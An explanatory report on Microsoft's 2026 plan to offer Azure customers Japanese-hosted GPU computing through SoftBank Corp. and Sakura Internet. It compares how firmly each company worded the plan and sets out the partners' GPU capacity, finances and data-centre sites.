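# Microsoft's 2026 partnerships with SoftBank and Sakura Internet for AI computing in Japan

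## What was announced on 3 April 2026, and how firm it was

On 3 April 2026 Microsoft announced that it would invest $10 billion (about ¥1.6 trillion) in Japan from 2026 through 2029. As part of the plan, it would collaborate with two Japanese companies, the telecom operator SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, a cloud and data-centre company headquartered in Osaka. Microsoft would have a joint service with each company that let Microsoft's cloud customers run artificial intelligence on processors the partner operates, and the customers' data would stay in Japan.

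Neither joint service was on sale that day. Microsoft wrote in English of services that Japanese providers "will offer", while Sakura told its investors on the same date that it had no specific decisions to report. This difference matters more than the $10 billion to an organisation considering one of these services for sensitive work.

### The basic terms

A cloud is computing, storage and software that customers rent over a network instead of owning the machines. Azure is Microsoft's cloud. A manufacturer that uses Azure might store its design files there, run its accounts on it and rent extra computers for a week when it has a large simulation to run. Microsoft ordinarily runs both the software the customer sees and the machines underneath.

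A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which developers train and run most AI models. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but they also suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. Training a large model can take hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together, and few organisations want to buy that many, so most rent them. The data centres that house the chips need space and a lot of power. *Microsoft To Invest $10bn For Japan AI Data Centres* (2026), an AFP report published by Channels Television, notes that Japan is short of space and that its power is relatively expensive.

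Two other terms recur throughout what the companies published and are easily confused. Data residency means that data stays inside a given country, both in storage and during processing. Data sovereignty is broader and means that the country's own law and operators decide who can access the data and who can cut off the service.

If a hospital in Osaka keeps patient scans on servers in Tokyo run by a foreign company, it has data residency because the scans never leave Japan. But a court in the company's home country might order the company to hand over the scans, or the government there might order it to suspend the hospital's account. The hospital could do little about either, so it lacks full data sovereignty.

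The Japanese news agency Kyodo, in a report that day carried by Bernama as *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026), defined data sovereignty somewhat more narrowly, as the principle that data should fall under the laws of the country where they are generated, collected or stored. That definition leaves out who operates the machines, which is the main thing SoftBank and Sakura would change. Microsoft already has data centres in Japan and is expanding them, so it would not need a Japanese partner if customers wanted only data residency. The partners can add a Japanese company in charge of the hardware, plus whatever extra GPUs they can bring.

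### The pledge and the meeting with the prime minister

Microsoft's $10 billion plan has three pillars: Technology, Trust and Talent. Technology covers the company's own infrastructure in Japan and its work with SoftBank and Sakura. Trust covers cybersecurity projects with Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and National Police Agency. Talent is a promise to train more than one million engineers, developers and workers by 2030. The plan follows a two-year, $2.9 billion pledge made in April 2024. The new plan averages $2.5 billion a year, compared with $1.45 billion under the old pledge.

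Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on the day of the announcement. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded the visit in one sentence, as a courtesy call. Journalists attended the start of the meeting. Kyodo reported that Smith told Takaichi Microsoft was making its "biggest investment decision in Japan" and could give the Japanese economy the support it needed for the future. He also said that Microsoft would work with the two Japanese companies and that the money would go to training and cybersecurity as well as technology.

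Prime Minister Takaichi called the plan "very meaningful" for Japan's data sovereignty. In a written comment that Microsoft included in its statement, she welcomed the size of the investment as support for Japan's long-term growth. She also singled out the ability to use GPUs from Sakura and SoftBank together with cloud services, which she called highly significant "from the perspective of safeguarding data sovereignty".

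Takaichi's comment is limited evidence. She wrote as though customers could already use Japanese GPUs through a cloud, or were sure to be able to, but she did not mention a government order, a subsidy or a date. A prime minister's welcome makes it more embarrassing for the companies to drop the idea, but it adds nothing to what they had agreed.

### How each company worded the promise

The companies' own statements appear in three documents: Microsoft's statement in English, a joint press release in Japanese from Sakura and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, and a short stock-exchange filing by Sakura. Sakura Internet published the filing and the joint release together as *当社に関する一部報道について* (2026), roughly "On certain media reports about our company". SoftBank's position comes from a quote by its president, Junichi Miyakawa, in Microsoft's statement.

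| Where the words appear | Who stands behind them | What they amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the English statement from Microsoft | Microsoft | Domestic providers "will offer" GPU services through Azure |
| Quotation from Junichi Miyakawa in the English statement | SoftBank | Azure customers "will be able to" use SoftBank's AI computing platform |
| Quotation from Kunihiro Tanaka, Sakura's president, in the English statement | Sakura | Sakura is "exploring the potential" to offer options to customers |
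| Joint release in Japanese from Sakura Internet and Microsoft Japan | Microsoft Japan and Sakura | The two companies have begun to study joint development |
| Stock-exchange filing by Sakura Internet | Sakura | Talks continue, with nothing specific decided |

Microsoft's sentence is the firmest of the five, but its grammatical subject is "domestic providers", so Microsoft was predicting what two other companies would do. One of them, Sakura, described itself as still exploring a few paragraphs later in the same statement. A reader of the English text alone could therefore see that "will offer" was too firm, at least for Sakura.

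The tenses elsewhere in the statement also suggest that the partners' GPU services were not yet available. Microsoft wrote that GitHub Enterprise Cloud, its service for storing and managing software code, "now offers" data residency in Japan, and that in February it had expanded Azure Local, a version of Azure that customers run on their own hardware, without a connection to the public cloud if necessary. Customers could already request both in April 2026. Microsoft used the future tense for the partners' GPU services. In the next sentence it used the present tense, writing that the infrastructure "provides an important foundation" for developing Japanese language models, but it was explaining the infrastructure's purpose and named no service that customers could already order.

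The commitment in the Japanese release is weaker still. According to its headline, Microsoft Japan and Sakura had begun a study towards jointly developing a "solution". Before they could sell a service, the companies would still have to finish the study, decide to go ahead, and build and test the product. A note at the end of the release adds that the content reflects plans at that time, and that both the form of the offering and its technical specifications may change. Microsoft Japan put its name to all of this, so the caution is hard to attribute to Sakura alone.

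The release describes the goal in more detail than how far the work had progressed. Under the arrangement the companies were studying, a customer would keep assets such as language models in Japan and work within the Azure environment, while Sakura's GPUs supplied the computing power. The customer would also get an application layer, a user interface, management functions and surrounding services. The companies promised that customers would keep Azure's flexibility and could develop and run their AI systems with confidentiality and data sovereignty secured. The sovereignty claim depends heavily on which company would operate the management functions, which the companies did not specify.

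In the release, Microsoft Japan's president, Miki Tsusaka, was pleased that the choice of infrastructure would grow, as if the outcome were settled. But Sakura's president, Tanaka, wrote that the company would use the joint study to examine whether it could offer such options.

Sakura's filing, which is a few lines long, responded to press reports that day about the study with Microsoft Japan. The company confirmed the study, referred investors to the joint release, and said that discussions were under way but nothing specific had been settled.

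Listed Japanese companies often use some version of that sentence when the press reports on talks in progress, so it is not a sign that Sakura had doubts about the project. But Sakura wrote it for people who might trade its shares on the news, which gave it good reason to be careful, whereas companies write press releases to please a different audience. The filing also agrees with the joint release and with Tanaka's quotation in English. Since these three texts are consistent and only one optimistic sentence suggests otherwise, the sensible reading is that on 3 April the Sakura joint service was a study with a stated aim.

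It is harder to judge how firm SoftBank's commitment was. Miyakawa said without qualification that Azure customers would be able to use SoftBank's platform from inside the Azure environment, even for work that demands a high level of confidentiality and data sovereignty. There are reasons to think this statement had a basis in existing work. SoftBank (2025) announced that it had launched an "AI computing platform" on 22 December 2025, and Miyakawa was probably referring to the same one. Microsoft Japan and SoftBank had also unveiled an alliance on cloud services and AI on 2 August 2023 (SoftBank, 2023).

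The platform and the old alliance do not amount to a joint service. Miyakawa gave no date, did not describe how the link would work, and did not mention a contract. A sentence of praise in another company's press release is a very weak commitment. The unhedged wording may mean that SoftBank was further along than Sakura, but it may equally mean that SoftBank's statement was drafted less cautiously. The SoftBank joint service therefore counts as a declared intention on that date, and the wording alone does not show whether it was nearer to a product than Sakura's.

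News reports mostly left out these differences. Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026) said Microsoft would team up with both partners "to build a system" on which Azure users in Japan could complete their data processing. That is a fair account of the aim, but "build" implies a much firmer commitment than "begin to study". Kim (2026), in *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI and cyber defence*, reported for Reuters that the work with domestic firms would let companies and government agencies keep sensitive data in the country while using Azure. The regulatory news service MLex was more careful about the hardware. The opening summary of its *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI infrastructure* (2026) says only that the two Japanese companies are "expected to provide" GPUs and other computing resources. None of these short reports mentioned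 that Sakura had told investors it had nothing specific to announce. A reader who relied on the wire reports would reasonably have thought that construction was about to start.

### Which SoftBank

The reports also differ on which SoftBank company is the partner. Kyodo named SoftBank Group Corp. and described it as a major investment and technology company. AFP wrote "SoftBank Group" in its text, but its photo caption identified Miyakawa, pictured with Smith and Takaichi, as president of SoftBank Corp. Jiji named SoftBank Corp. Microsoft wrote only "SoftBank" in its main text, which probably started the confusion, but attributed the quotation to the president and chief executive of SoftBank Corp.

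The partner is SoftBank Corp., which runs the telecom business and the AI computing platform that Miyakawa offered to Azure customers. Its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., is a separate company with its own shareholders. The two sometimes take part in the same deal. When they set up a venture to rent out AI computing in the United States, provisionally named SB Neo, SoftBank Corp. took 51% and SoftBank Group Corp. took 49%, according to SoftBank Group.

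The accounts, security certificates and service terms that matter to a prospective customer are those of SoftBank Corp., not its parent, SoftBank Group. An announcement by SoftBank Group about an investment abroad is not evidence about GPUs in Japan. SoftBank Group has also promised nothing if the joint service never appears or fails in use.

### The uses the companies had in mind

Microsoft and its partners named a small set of customers for whom an ordinary cloud might not be suitable. The joint release lists developers of Japanese large language models first. These models learn from a huge body of text to produce and analyse language, and several Japanese organisations want ones that handle Japanese especially well. For such developers, the finished model and the text used to train it are the valuable assets, which explains why the joint release refers to keeping language models, and not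 just customer records, in the country.

The second use is physical AI, the industry's term for AI that controls physical machines. Microsoft's statement and the joint release both give robotics and precision manufacturing as examples. The sensitive data here would include sensor readings from a production line or the exact movements of an assembly robot. A manufacturer could lose a commercial advantage if a rival obtained this data, even though it contains no personal information.

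The documents differ on the third use, confidential government data. In their joint release, Microsoft Japan and Sakura listed government and public bodies with highly confidential data among those that need such infrastructure, and said that options within Japan are limited. The corresponding passage of Microsoft's English statement mentions only language models and physical AI. Miyakawa referred to confidential areas but did not name the government as a customer.

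The companies identified a need among public bodies, but they did not claim that any ministry had agreed to use a joint service or that one had passed the government's security checks. Sakura mentioned in the release that the government's Digital Agency had selected its existing cloud, Sakura no Cloud, for the Government Cloud, the set of commercial clouds that the agency has approved for national and local government systems. That selection did not cover the joint service, which did not yet have a specification to assess.

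Microsoft also promised less than some of these users want. In the sentence about GPU services, it committed to data residency. Takaichi and Miyakawa mention data sovereignty in their comments, and the joint release describes it as something the planned arrangement would secure. The English statement comes close to sovereignty when it describes demanding workloads that need GPU infrastructure "managed by domestic operators", but it makes no commitment about whose law would govern access to the data or who could suspend the service. Residency could satisfy a developer whose only worry is that a model might leave the country, but not a ministry worried about foreign court orders.

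### What the documents leave out

Microsoft, SoftBank and Sakura gave no figures for the partnerships. Elsewhere in its statement, Microsoft did give figures, saying that about 580,000 union members would get basic AI training and that a research grant programme would total $1 million.

Nobody stated how much of the $10 billion would go to SoftBank and Sakura. Microsoft gave one total for the whole plan, whose commitments included expanding its own infrastructure and collaborating with domestic companies. The partners' share could be large, or it could be nothing if SoftBank and Sakura pay for their own equipment and Microsoft only connects it to Azure. Citing the $10 billion as the budget for the partnerships would be a mistake until one of the companies publishes a figure for them.

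Microsoft and its partners also did not say who would buy the GPUs. Miyakawa referred to SoftBank's platform, and the joint release to Sakura's, which suggests that each partner would supply machines it owns or leases. This could work in several ways. For example, Microsoft might commit to renting a fixed number of GPUs, and the partner could then borrow against the contract to expand. Or Microsoft might only list the partner's service and refer customers to it, leaving the partner to bear the cost of idle chips. For Sakura, the smaller of the two partners, the choice between these could determine how large the joint service becomes.

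Capacity figures are missing as well. The joint release says that Sakura built its AI computing base from "many" GPUs, but not how many of them Azure customers could use or which chip models they would get. A company might need only a handful of GPUs to query an existing language model about its own documents, but training a new model from scratch could require thousands at once, for weeks, with fast links between them. The omission is serious because Microsoft presented the partnerships as a foundation for training new models, where "scalable compute" is essential.

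The companies published no prices or launch date, and they did not explain whether a customer would pay Microsoft, the partner or both. Microsoft's investment as a whole covers 2026 to 2029, but the company set no deadline within that period for either joint service.

Sakura promised in its filing to promptly publish any further facts it has to disclose. That would probably include a contract big enough to affect its results, so its stock-exchange announcements are a better place to look for a firm commitment than either company's press releases.

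## What Sakura Internet can supply

Sakura is far smaller than Microsoft. Its president, Kunihiro Tanaka, founded it in December 1996 while studying at a technical college in Maizuru, and its first business was renting out web servers. By March 2026 it had 1,135 employees. Sakura Internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), the annual results presentation of 27 April, reports sales of ¥35.3 billion (about $220 million) for fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026). Most of that came from ordinary cloud services, server rental and project work. The GPU infrastructure business brought in ¥8.1 billion, and Sakura expected this to more than double within a year.

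### The machines and the site

Sakura's main GPU product is Koukaryoku PHY ("koukaryoku" means roughly "high firepower"). It is a bare-metal service, so customers rent whole physical servers for their exclusive use. This suits developers who are training a large model, need the full speed of the chips for weeks and want to choose the software. Customers also need engineers who can run the servers.

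For smaller jobs, Sakura rents GPUs through containers or virtual machines, which give a customer an isolated environment without a whole server. It also has Sakura ONE, a supercomputer that its staff manage for customers, and AI Engine, which lets developers send requests to a ready-made model without handling a GPU. Sakura and Microsoft have not said which of these a joint service would use.

According to the April presentation, Sakura had installed about 5,400 GPUs by then. They span three generations of Nvidia chips, from the H100 (the oldest) to the B200 (the newest).

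| GPU | Number | Start of service | Spending, with related equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 2,840 | January 2024 to April 2025 | ¥16.7 billion |
| H200 | 1,072 | June 2025 | ¥7.9 billion |
| B200 | About 1,500 | August 2025 and February 2026 | ¥18.8 billion |

More than half of the fleet is H100s. These still work well for running trained models and training smaller ones, but Azure customers who want the newest hardware would have to compete for the 1,500 B200s.

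Sakura's main site for this hardware is Ishikari, on the coast of Hokkaido near Sapporo. The company opened two buildings there in November 2011 and a third in December 2016. In 2025 it added a data centre made of prefabricated containers, with liquid cooling for the chips. Containers need less construction work on site. Sakura cited long waits for equipment and rising building costs when it approved about ¥17 billion for two stages of them in June 2024.

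Sakura should have enough space in the near term. In March 2025 it decided to fit out two more zones of the third building, at about ¥2.5 billion each, partly to keep room for possible large orders. A year later it told investors that it had spare room and was ready to receive new GPUs.

Japan's economy ministry approved two Sakura investment plans, one of about ¥13 billion and one of about ¥100 billion, under a programme to secure the domestic supply of cloud services. The ministry will cover about half the cost, up to ¥57.5 billion. Sakura says it could not have invested on this scale alone, which is plausible given its net assets of ¥30 billion. By the end of March 2026, the company had spent ¥52.1 billion of the combined ¥113 billion.

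### From too many GPUs to none spare

Sakura began fiscal 2025 forecasting ¥15.8 billion in GPU sales and an operating profit of ¥3.8 billion for the year, according to Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, a digest for investors. GPU sales instead fell by about half in the first quarter, from ¥2.7 billion in January–March 2025 to ¥1.4 billion in April–June. Sakura Internet's *第27期中間報告書* (2025), its half-year report to shareholders, reports the end of a large contract and an operating loss of ¥920 million for the six months.

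The timing was unlucky, and Sakura's purchase of extra chips made the problem worse. Sakura had announced in April 2024 that it would buy B200s, but Nvidia's newest chips were running late. That October it ordered 1,072 H200s to fill the gap and kept the B200 order, according to Sakura Internet's *GPU クラウドサービスへの追加投資に関するお知らせ* (2024). Both generations came into service in the summer of 2025, just after the large contract had ended. GPUs depreciate at the same rate whether or not anyone rents them, so the idle machines reduced Sakura's earnings. Competition was also pushing rental prices down.

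By November Sakura had cut its forecast for the year's operating profit to ¥350 million, according to the investor publication Bridge Report (2025). It ended the year with an operating loss of ¥403 million, compared with a profit of ¥4.1 billion the year before. GPU infrastructure sales were ¥8.1 billion, about half the original forecast, but the comparison is rough because Sakura had meanwhile moved some services out of that category.

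Tanaka said in October 2025 that B200s were hard to sell because few people needed that much performance immediately. A contract in February 2026 turned the business round. A large Japanese company, which Sakura has not named, took about 1,100 newly installed B200s until March 2028. *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉* (茶山, 2026), a report in the business magazine Toyo Keizai on how supply and demand reversed within a year, cites people connected with Sakura who said the company had narrowly survived.

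GPU sales in January–March 2026 reached ¥3.5 billion, nearly double those of the previous quarter, and Sakura made an operating profit again.

Sakura then received two orders from public bodies. On 13 April it disclosed an order of about ¥3.8 billion from a national institution for generative AI, with delivery by March 2027, according to japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large Order for Generative AI* (2026). In May the National Institute of Informatics, a state research institute, placed an order of about ¥2.5 billion, also for the period to March 2027. Together the two orders equal roughly a third of the ¥18.4 billion in GPU sales that Sakura forecast for fiscal 2026. Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project* reports that Sakana AI, a private Japanese developer, also chose Koukaryoku PHY for a project under a state-backed programme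 for building AI models.

On 28 July Sakura raised its operating profit forecast for the year from ¥1.5 billion to ¥2.5 billion. Tanaka wrote on X that day that the surplus GPUs he had posted about the year before were now all in operation.

The accounts support his post, though it does not give a measured utilisation rate. In April–June, sales rose 48.6% from a year earlier to ¥11.1 billion and operating profit was ¥1.23 billion, according to Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). The summary attributes the results to strong demand and high use of the GPUs. That quarter's profit was almost half the full-year total in the raised forecast. The forecast implies an average of about ¥420 million for the other three quarters, so either Sakura was being cautious or it expected costs to rise.

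### What is left for Azure customers

If every GPU already has a user, Sakura cannot offer many to Azure customers without buying more or waiting for contracts to end. A link to Azure would have been most useful in the summer of 2025, when machines were idle. By the time Sakura confirmed its study with Microsoft in April 2026, the surplus was disappearing.

The known contracts give some idea of when capacity could become available. The two public orders run to March 2027, though the customers may renew them, and nobody has said which chips they use. The 1,100 B200s stay with their tenant for another year after that. In the meantime, turnover among smaller customers could free enough servers for a trial of a joint service, but probably not enough for a company that wants hundreds of GPUs at once.

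On the day Sakura raised its forecast, its board approved about ¥26 billion for servers with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after the B200, and for network and storage equipment. Sakura Internet's *生成AI向けサービスへの投資に関するお知らせ* (2026), the filing on the purchase, gives January 2027 as the planned delivery date and lists the start of service as undecided. Sakura said it was responding to demand from companies, research institutions and the public sector. It did not mention Microsoft or Azure, so the filing does not show that any of these servers are set aside for a joint service.

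The filing also omits the number of GPUs, but other purchases allow a rough estimate. Sakura spent ¥13.5 billion on the batch of about 1,100 B200s and the equipment around them, or about ¥12 million per GPU. At that price, ¥26 billion would buy about 2,100. Prices have risen since. GMO Internet, a Japanese competitor, planned in April 2026 to pay ¥6.9 billion for up to 42 servers with Nvidia's B300, which is newer than the B200, according to japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026). Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about ¥20 million per GPU, and Sakura's budget would buy fewer than 1,300. Rubin servers are newer still and probably cost more. The order is therefore likely to add roughly 1,000 GPUs, which would increase Sakura's total by about a fifth and its computing power by more, because each new chip is faster.

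The January 2027 date may also be optimistic. Sakura put its first B200s into service 16 months after announcing their purchase. Rubin is now Nvidia's newest generation, as Blackwell was then, and Sakura has declined to name a date for opening the service.

The purchase is a large financial risk for Sakura. In April the company was considering whether to buy next-generation GPUs and had budgeted ¥19.8 billion for all its investment in the year, from buildings to ordinary servers. Three months later it committed more than that to a single order, which equals about 86% of its net assets in March. It plans to pay mainly with bank loans. The filing does not mention a subsidy, although the order may qualify for one under the approved plans. If demand drops again in 2027, Sakura will be repaying those loans while chips sit idle, as they did in 2025. A commitment from Microsoft to rent part of the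 new capacity would reduce that risk considerably, but neither company has announced one.

For the years after Rubin, Sakura is considering modular data centres for AI, which it could build quickly and run efficiently with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the engineering group. The two companies announced a memorandum on the idea on 18 November 2026. Mitsubishi Heavy's chief strategy officer, Masayuki Suematsu, spoke of an AI foundation "fast enough to keep pace with demand".

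The trade site Cloud Watch's *三菱重工とさくらインターネット、ソブリンAIインフラの構築に向けた協業を検討* (2026) describes the memorandum between MHI and Sakura Internet as an agreement to study working together, with an alliance in view. Evertiq's *MHI partners with SAKURA to build Japan's sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026) also says that the companies will explore collaboration, although its headline suggests construction. This collaboration is still at about the same stage as the study with Microsoft was in April, so it is not a reliable source of capacity for AI projects planned for 2027.

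### How much computing 1,100 GPUs is

The Rubin order is probably similar in size to the batch of B200s that Sakura rented out in February. Manufacturers usually put eight such GPUs in a server, so 1,100 of them fill about 138 servers.

This figure can be checked against TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which placed a B200 machine at Sakura 63rd in June 2026 and gave it 185,920 cores. The list counts each of a B200's 148 processing blocks as one core, so a server with eight B200s and two 72-core Intel processors has 1,328 cores. The machine's total equals exactly 140 such servers, or 1,120 GPUs. The machine dates from 2026, so its GPUs are very probably the same batch, though TOP500 does not list its users.

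Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU B200 server at a little over 14 kilowatts at full load. At that rate, the whole batch would draw about 2 megawatts, or perhaps 2.5 with cooling and networking. That is roughly what 5,000 Japanese homes use on average. Some of the largest AI data centres use hundreds of times as much.

Still, 1,100 B200 GPUs are enough to train a serious language model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A B200 can do about 2.25 quadrillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and developers often achieve around 40% of that. On those assumptions, 1,100 GPUs could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens in three months. That would cover much of what Japanese developers might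 want from a model of their own, though the leading American laboratories train on clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more.

During those three months, nobody else could use the machines. A joint service with about 1,000 GPUs could serve one customer training a large model from scratch, or more than a hundred customers who each rent a single server to run or adapt an existing model. The second arrangement looks more realistic for a service that companies would order through Azure, but it falls well short of the "foundation" for Japanese model development described in Microsoft's announcement.

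Sakura's ¥26 billion for Rubin servers is about 1.6% of the ¥1.6 trillion that Microsoft pledged for Japan. Sakura is borrowing that money itself, so the comparison shows only relative size. Even Sakura's full ¥113 billion plan for AI infrastructure, including subsidies, is only about 7% of Microsoft's pledge. Microsoft could expand Sakura's fleet several times over with a small fraction of its budget.

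### What Sakura stands to gain and lose

Sakura's shares jumped on 3 April, and ten days later the stock market valued the company at about ¥122 billion.

Sakura told investors in April that it wanted partners, including Microsoft Japan, to bring it customers it could not reach alone. Manufacturers are among the users Microsoft had in mind for the partnerships, but they account for only 5% of Sakura's sales, while information and communications companies account for almost half. Many manufacturers already use Azure, so they could try Sakura's GPUs without learning a new system or approving a new supplier. Sakura could also use Microsoft's software for managing users, data and models instead of writing its own.

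A broader set of customers would also make the GPU business steadier, because a few hundred smaller customers coming through Azure would not all leave at once. The trouble in 2025 began when a large contract ended, and the current recovery depends heavily on another that expires in March 2028.

Sakura risks becoming a subcontractor. Customers would work in the Azure environment, and if they also signed contracts with Microsoft and paid it directly, Sakura would supply only machines and electricity. Microsoft could then push for lower prices or send new customers to its own data centres in Japan. In its April presentation, Sakura described bare-metal rental as its source of growth for now, and the more profitable cloud services built on the hardware as its main business in the longer term. A joint service that used Sakura's machines but not its cloud services would work against that plan.

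It would also make Sakura's software compete with Microsoft's. Sakura's AI Engine already gives developers access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 Sakura announced previews of two more, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, in Sakura no Cloud's *【さくらのAI Engine】「Kimi-K2.6」提供終了* (2026). Microsoft sells access to models through Azure. A customer who reached Sakura's GPUs from inside Azure would see Microsoft's catalogue first and might never open Sakura's.

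The two companies also compete for the government's business. In a presentation, Sakura says it wants to become a credible alternative to the giant clouds, and it lists Azure among the American services alongside its own in the Government Cloud. Part of Sakura's appeal to public bodies is that it is Japanese. A ministry that could use Sakura's hardware while buying from Microsoft would have less reason to move its systems to Sakura.

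The terms will depend largely on how much Sakura needs the deal when it negotiates with Microsoft. In late 2025, Sakura had idle B200s and was losing money, so it might have accepted almost any tenant. Now that its GPUs are in full use, it can hold out for a good price and a visible role, at least until the Rubin servers arrive and it has to find customers for them.

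## What SoftBank can supply

SoftBank needs a deal with Microsoft far less than Sakura does. Its fiscal 2025 sales were ¥7.04 trillion (about $44 billion), roughly 200 times Sakura's, according to SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026). Cloud and AI services accounted for ¥255.8 billion, under 4% of SoftBank's sales but about seven times Sakura's total sales.

Miyakawa said at the results briefing on 11 May that SoftBank entered the partnership because companies were using more AI and worrying about data crossing borders, and because it already had AI computing infrastructure in Japan that it could provide "immediately" (SoftBank, *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025*, 2026). This suggests that the machines needed to meet the April promise already existed.

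### The GPUs in place

SoftBank built its AI computing platform in four steps. In July SoftBank (2025) described the first three, and in December SoftBank announced the fourth.

| Date | Nvidia generation | GPUs added | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Ampere | Over 2,000 | 0.7 exaflops |
| October 2024 | Hopper | Over 4,000 | 4.7 exaflops |
| July 2025 | Blackwell (B200) | Over 4,000 | 13.7 exaflops |
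| December 2025 | Blackwell (GB200) | 1,224 | About 17 exaflops (estimate) |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The estimate in the last row assumes that each new GPU has the speed implied by SoftBank's plans for the expanded platform.

If SoftBank has not retired any of these machines, it has more than 11,000 GPUs, about twice as many as Sakura had in April 2026. But the oldest are two generations behind Blackwell, and SoftBank uses many of the others itself. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions, which develops the Japanese language model Sarashina, was the first user of the B200s installed in July 2025.

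SoftBank's December machines are the most likely to serve Azure customers. SoftBank set them up both to rent out dedicated GPUs and to support Sarashina, and it has not published how it divides them. Even if customers got all 1,224 GPUs, that would be only slightly more than the batch of B200s that Sakura rented to one company in February. SoftBank designed this part of the platform to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs, which would make a real difference to a joint service.

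The economy ministry certified the platform under the same law that supports Sakura's investments. SoftBank says it will offer the computing power to a wide range of generative AI developers, and to companies and research institutions. Azure customers would therefore share the machines with SoftBank's direct customers.

### Sakai and Tomakomai

SoftBank needs two new data centres for any large increase. The first is in Sakai, near Osaka, at a former Sharp display factory. SoftBank plans 140 megawatts of power capacity there, enough for 110 exaflops of computing. Miyakawa compared this to 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs. About 44,000 of the newer, more powerful GB200 GPUs would reach the same total.

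When SoftBank agreed to buy the site in 2025, it aimed to open the data centre in 2026. In May 2026 Miyakawa said SoftBank was planning to launch it, but gave no date.

The other site is in Tomakomai, an industrial port city in Hokkaido, where SoftBank is building with its subsidiary IDC Frontier. Data Center Map's directory entry *Softbank Hokkaido* lists 50 megawatts for the first phase, plans for more than 300, and room for as much as 1 gigawatt. SoftBank expects to open the site by the end of March 2027.

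That schedule is tight. In SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era* (2026), an interview with employees on the project published in February, the manager responsible for construction said that a centre of this size normally takes about five years from concept to completion. SoftBank started planning this one around 2023. He put progress at 60 to 70%, but that figure included design studies, the choice of contractors and talks with officials as well as building work. A construction boom in Hokkaido had made contractors extremely hard to find. To save time on site, SoftBank chose backup power equipment that arrives in containers.

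Miyakawa wants Tomakomai to have several times as much computing power as Sakai, which will depend on later phases. At Sakai's ratio of computing power to electricity, the first phase's 50 megawatts would support about 40 exaflops, more than double the present platform but well short of Sakai's 110.

SoftBank must also equip the buildings with GPUs. Recent purchases by Sakura and GMO Internet suggest a price of ¥12 million to ¥20 million per GPU, including servers and related equipment. At those prices, 44,000 GPUs would cost about ¥530 billion to ¥880 billion before any subsidy or bulk discount. SoftBank has set aside ¥1 trillion for strategic investments in the three years to March 2029, but has already assigned ¥300 billion of it and may use some of the rest for acquisitions.

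SoftBank can probably afford to equip Sakai, but it would need outside money or have to give up other projects. Miyakawa said in May that the company would not fund all its AI investments from its own balance sheet and would choose carefully when to speed them up. A customer planning a project for 2027 should therefore ask how many GPUs are installed and available, since the megawatt figures describe only what the buildings could hold.

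### From a rack of chips to a usable service

SoftBank plans to sell much of this computing through a service called AI Data Center GPU Cloud, which would give customers less to manage than Sakura's bare-metal servers do. The service is a plausible basis for the Azure connection, but neither Microsoft nor SoftBank has confirmed this.

The hardware includes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. Fast links called NVLink connect the GPUs so they can work on one model almost as if they were a single large chip. Liquid cools the processors. SoftBank's 1,224 GPUs fill 17 of these racks.

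Few customers want a whole rack all the time, so SoftBank wrote Infrinia AI Cloud OS, software that divides the machines among customers and prepares them for use. SoftBank (2026) described how it works on 21 January. When a customer asks for a cluster (a group of machines that work together), Infrinia picks GPUs close to each other and changes the NVLink connections to suit the job. It also installs the operating system and drivers and sets up the network and storage. If the customer later enlarges or deletes the cluster, Infrinia changes the connections again.

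Infrinia encrypts communications within a cluster and separates each customer's cluster from the others. This protects customers from each other but leaves open how much SoftBank, as the operator, could see.

The customer then uses Kubernetes, open-source software that schedules programs across many machines. A robotics company might package its training program in containers and state how many GPUs it needs. Kubernetes finds machines for the containers, starts the containers and restarts any that fail. SoftBank would run Kubernetes for its customers, who could do it themselves but would need specialised staff to keep it working on a large GPU cluster.

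Customers who only want to use a trained model can choose one for SoftBank to run, then send it requests from their own software through an interface. The interface follows the same format as OpenAI's, so a company with an application built for OpenAI's models could switch without rewriting much of it. The company would still have to check that the new model was good enough for the task.

SoftBank also built Infrinia to connect to outside customer portals, customer management systems and billing systems, so that other data-centre operators could add the software to their own services. Microsoft might be able to use the same connections, which would save some work on a joint service, but SoftBank has not announced a link to Azure.

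A wholly owned American subsidiary of SoftBank develops Infrinia in Sunnyvale, California. Japanese staff could still run the service in Japan. But an organisation that wants to minimise foreign access should ask whether the American team can log in to the live system for maintenance, because SoftBank's promise to manage data within Japan does not rule that out.

Oladimeji (2026) pointed out in May, in *SoftBank to Roll out “AI Data Center GPU Cloud” Platform in Japan*, that SoftBank has not named the data centres that will host the service either. Most customers only need to know that the data centres are in Japan, but a ministry or bank that has to inspect a site, or keep a backup far from an earthquake zone, would need the location.

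### Whether the service has opened

On 25 May, SoftBank (2026) said it would launch AI Data Center GPU Cloud in October and began a beta test within its group of companies. It still described the software as a beta on 4 August, when it reported its quarterly results (SoftBank, 2026).

There is no clear sign that the service opened on time. SoftBank normally issues a press release for such a launch, and none seems to have appeared in October or November. It may have opened the service quietly or to selected customers, so the lack of an announcement does not prove a delay. Until SoftBank confirms a launch, it is safest to assume that an ordinary company cannot yet sign up.

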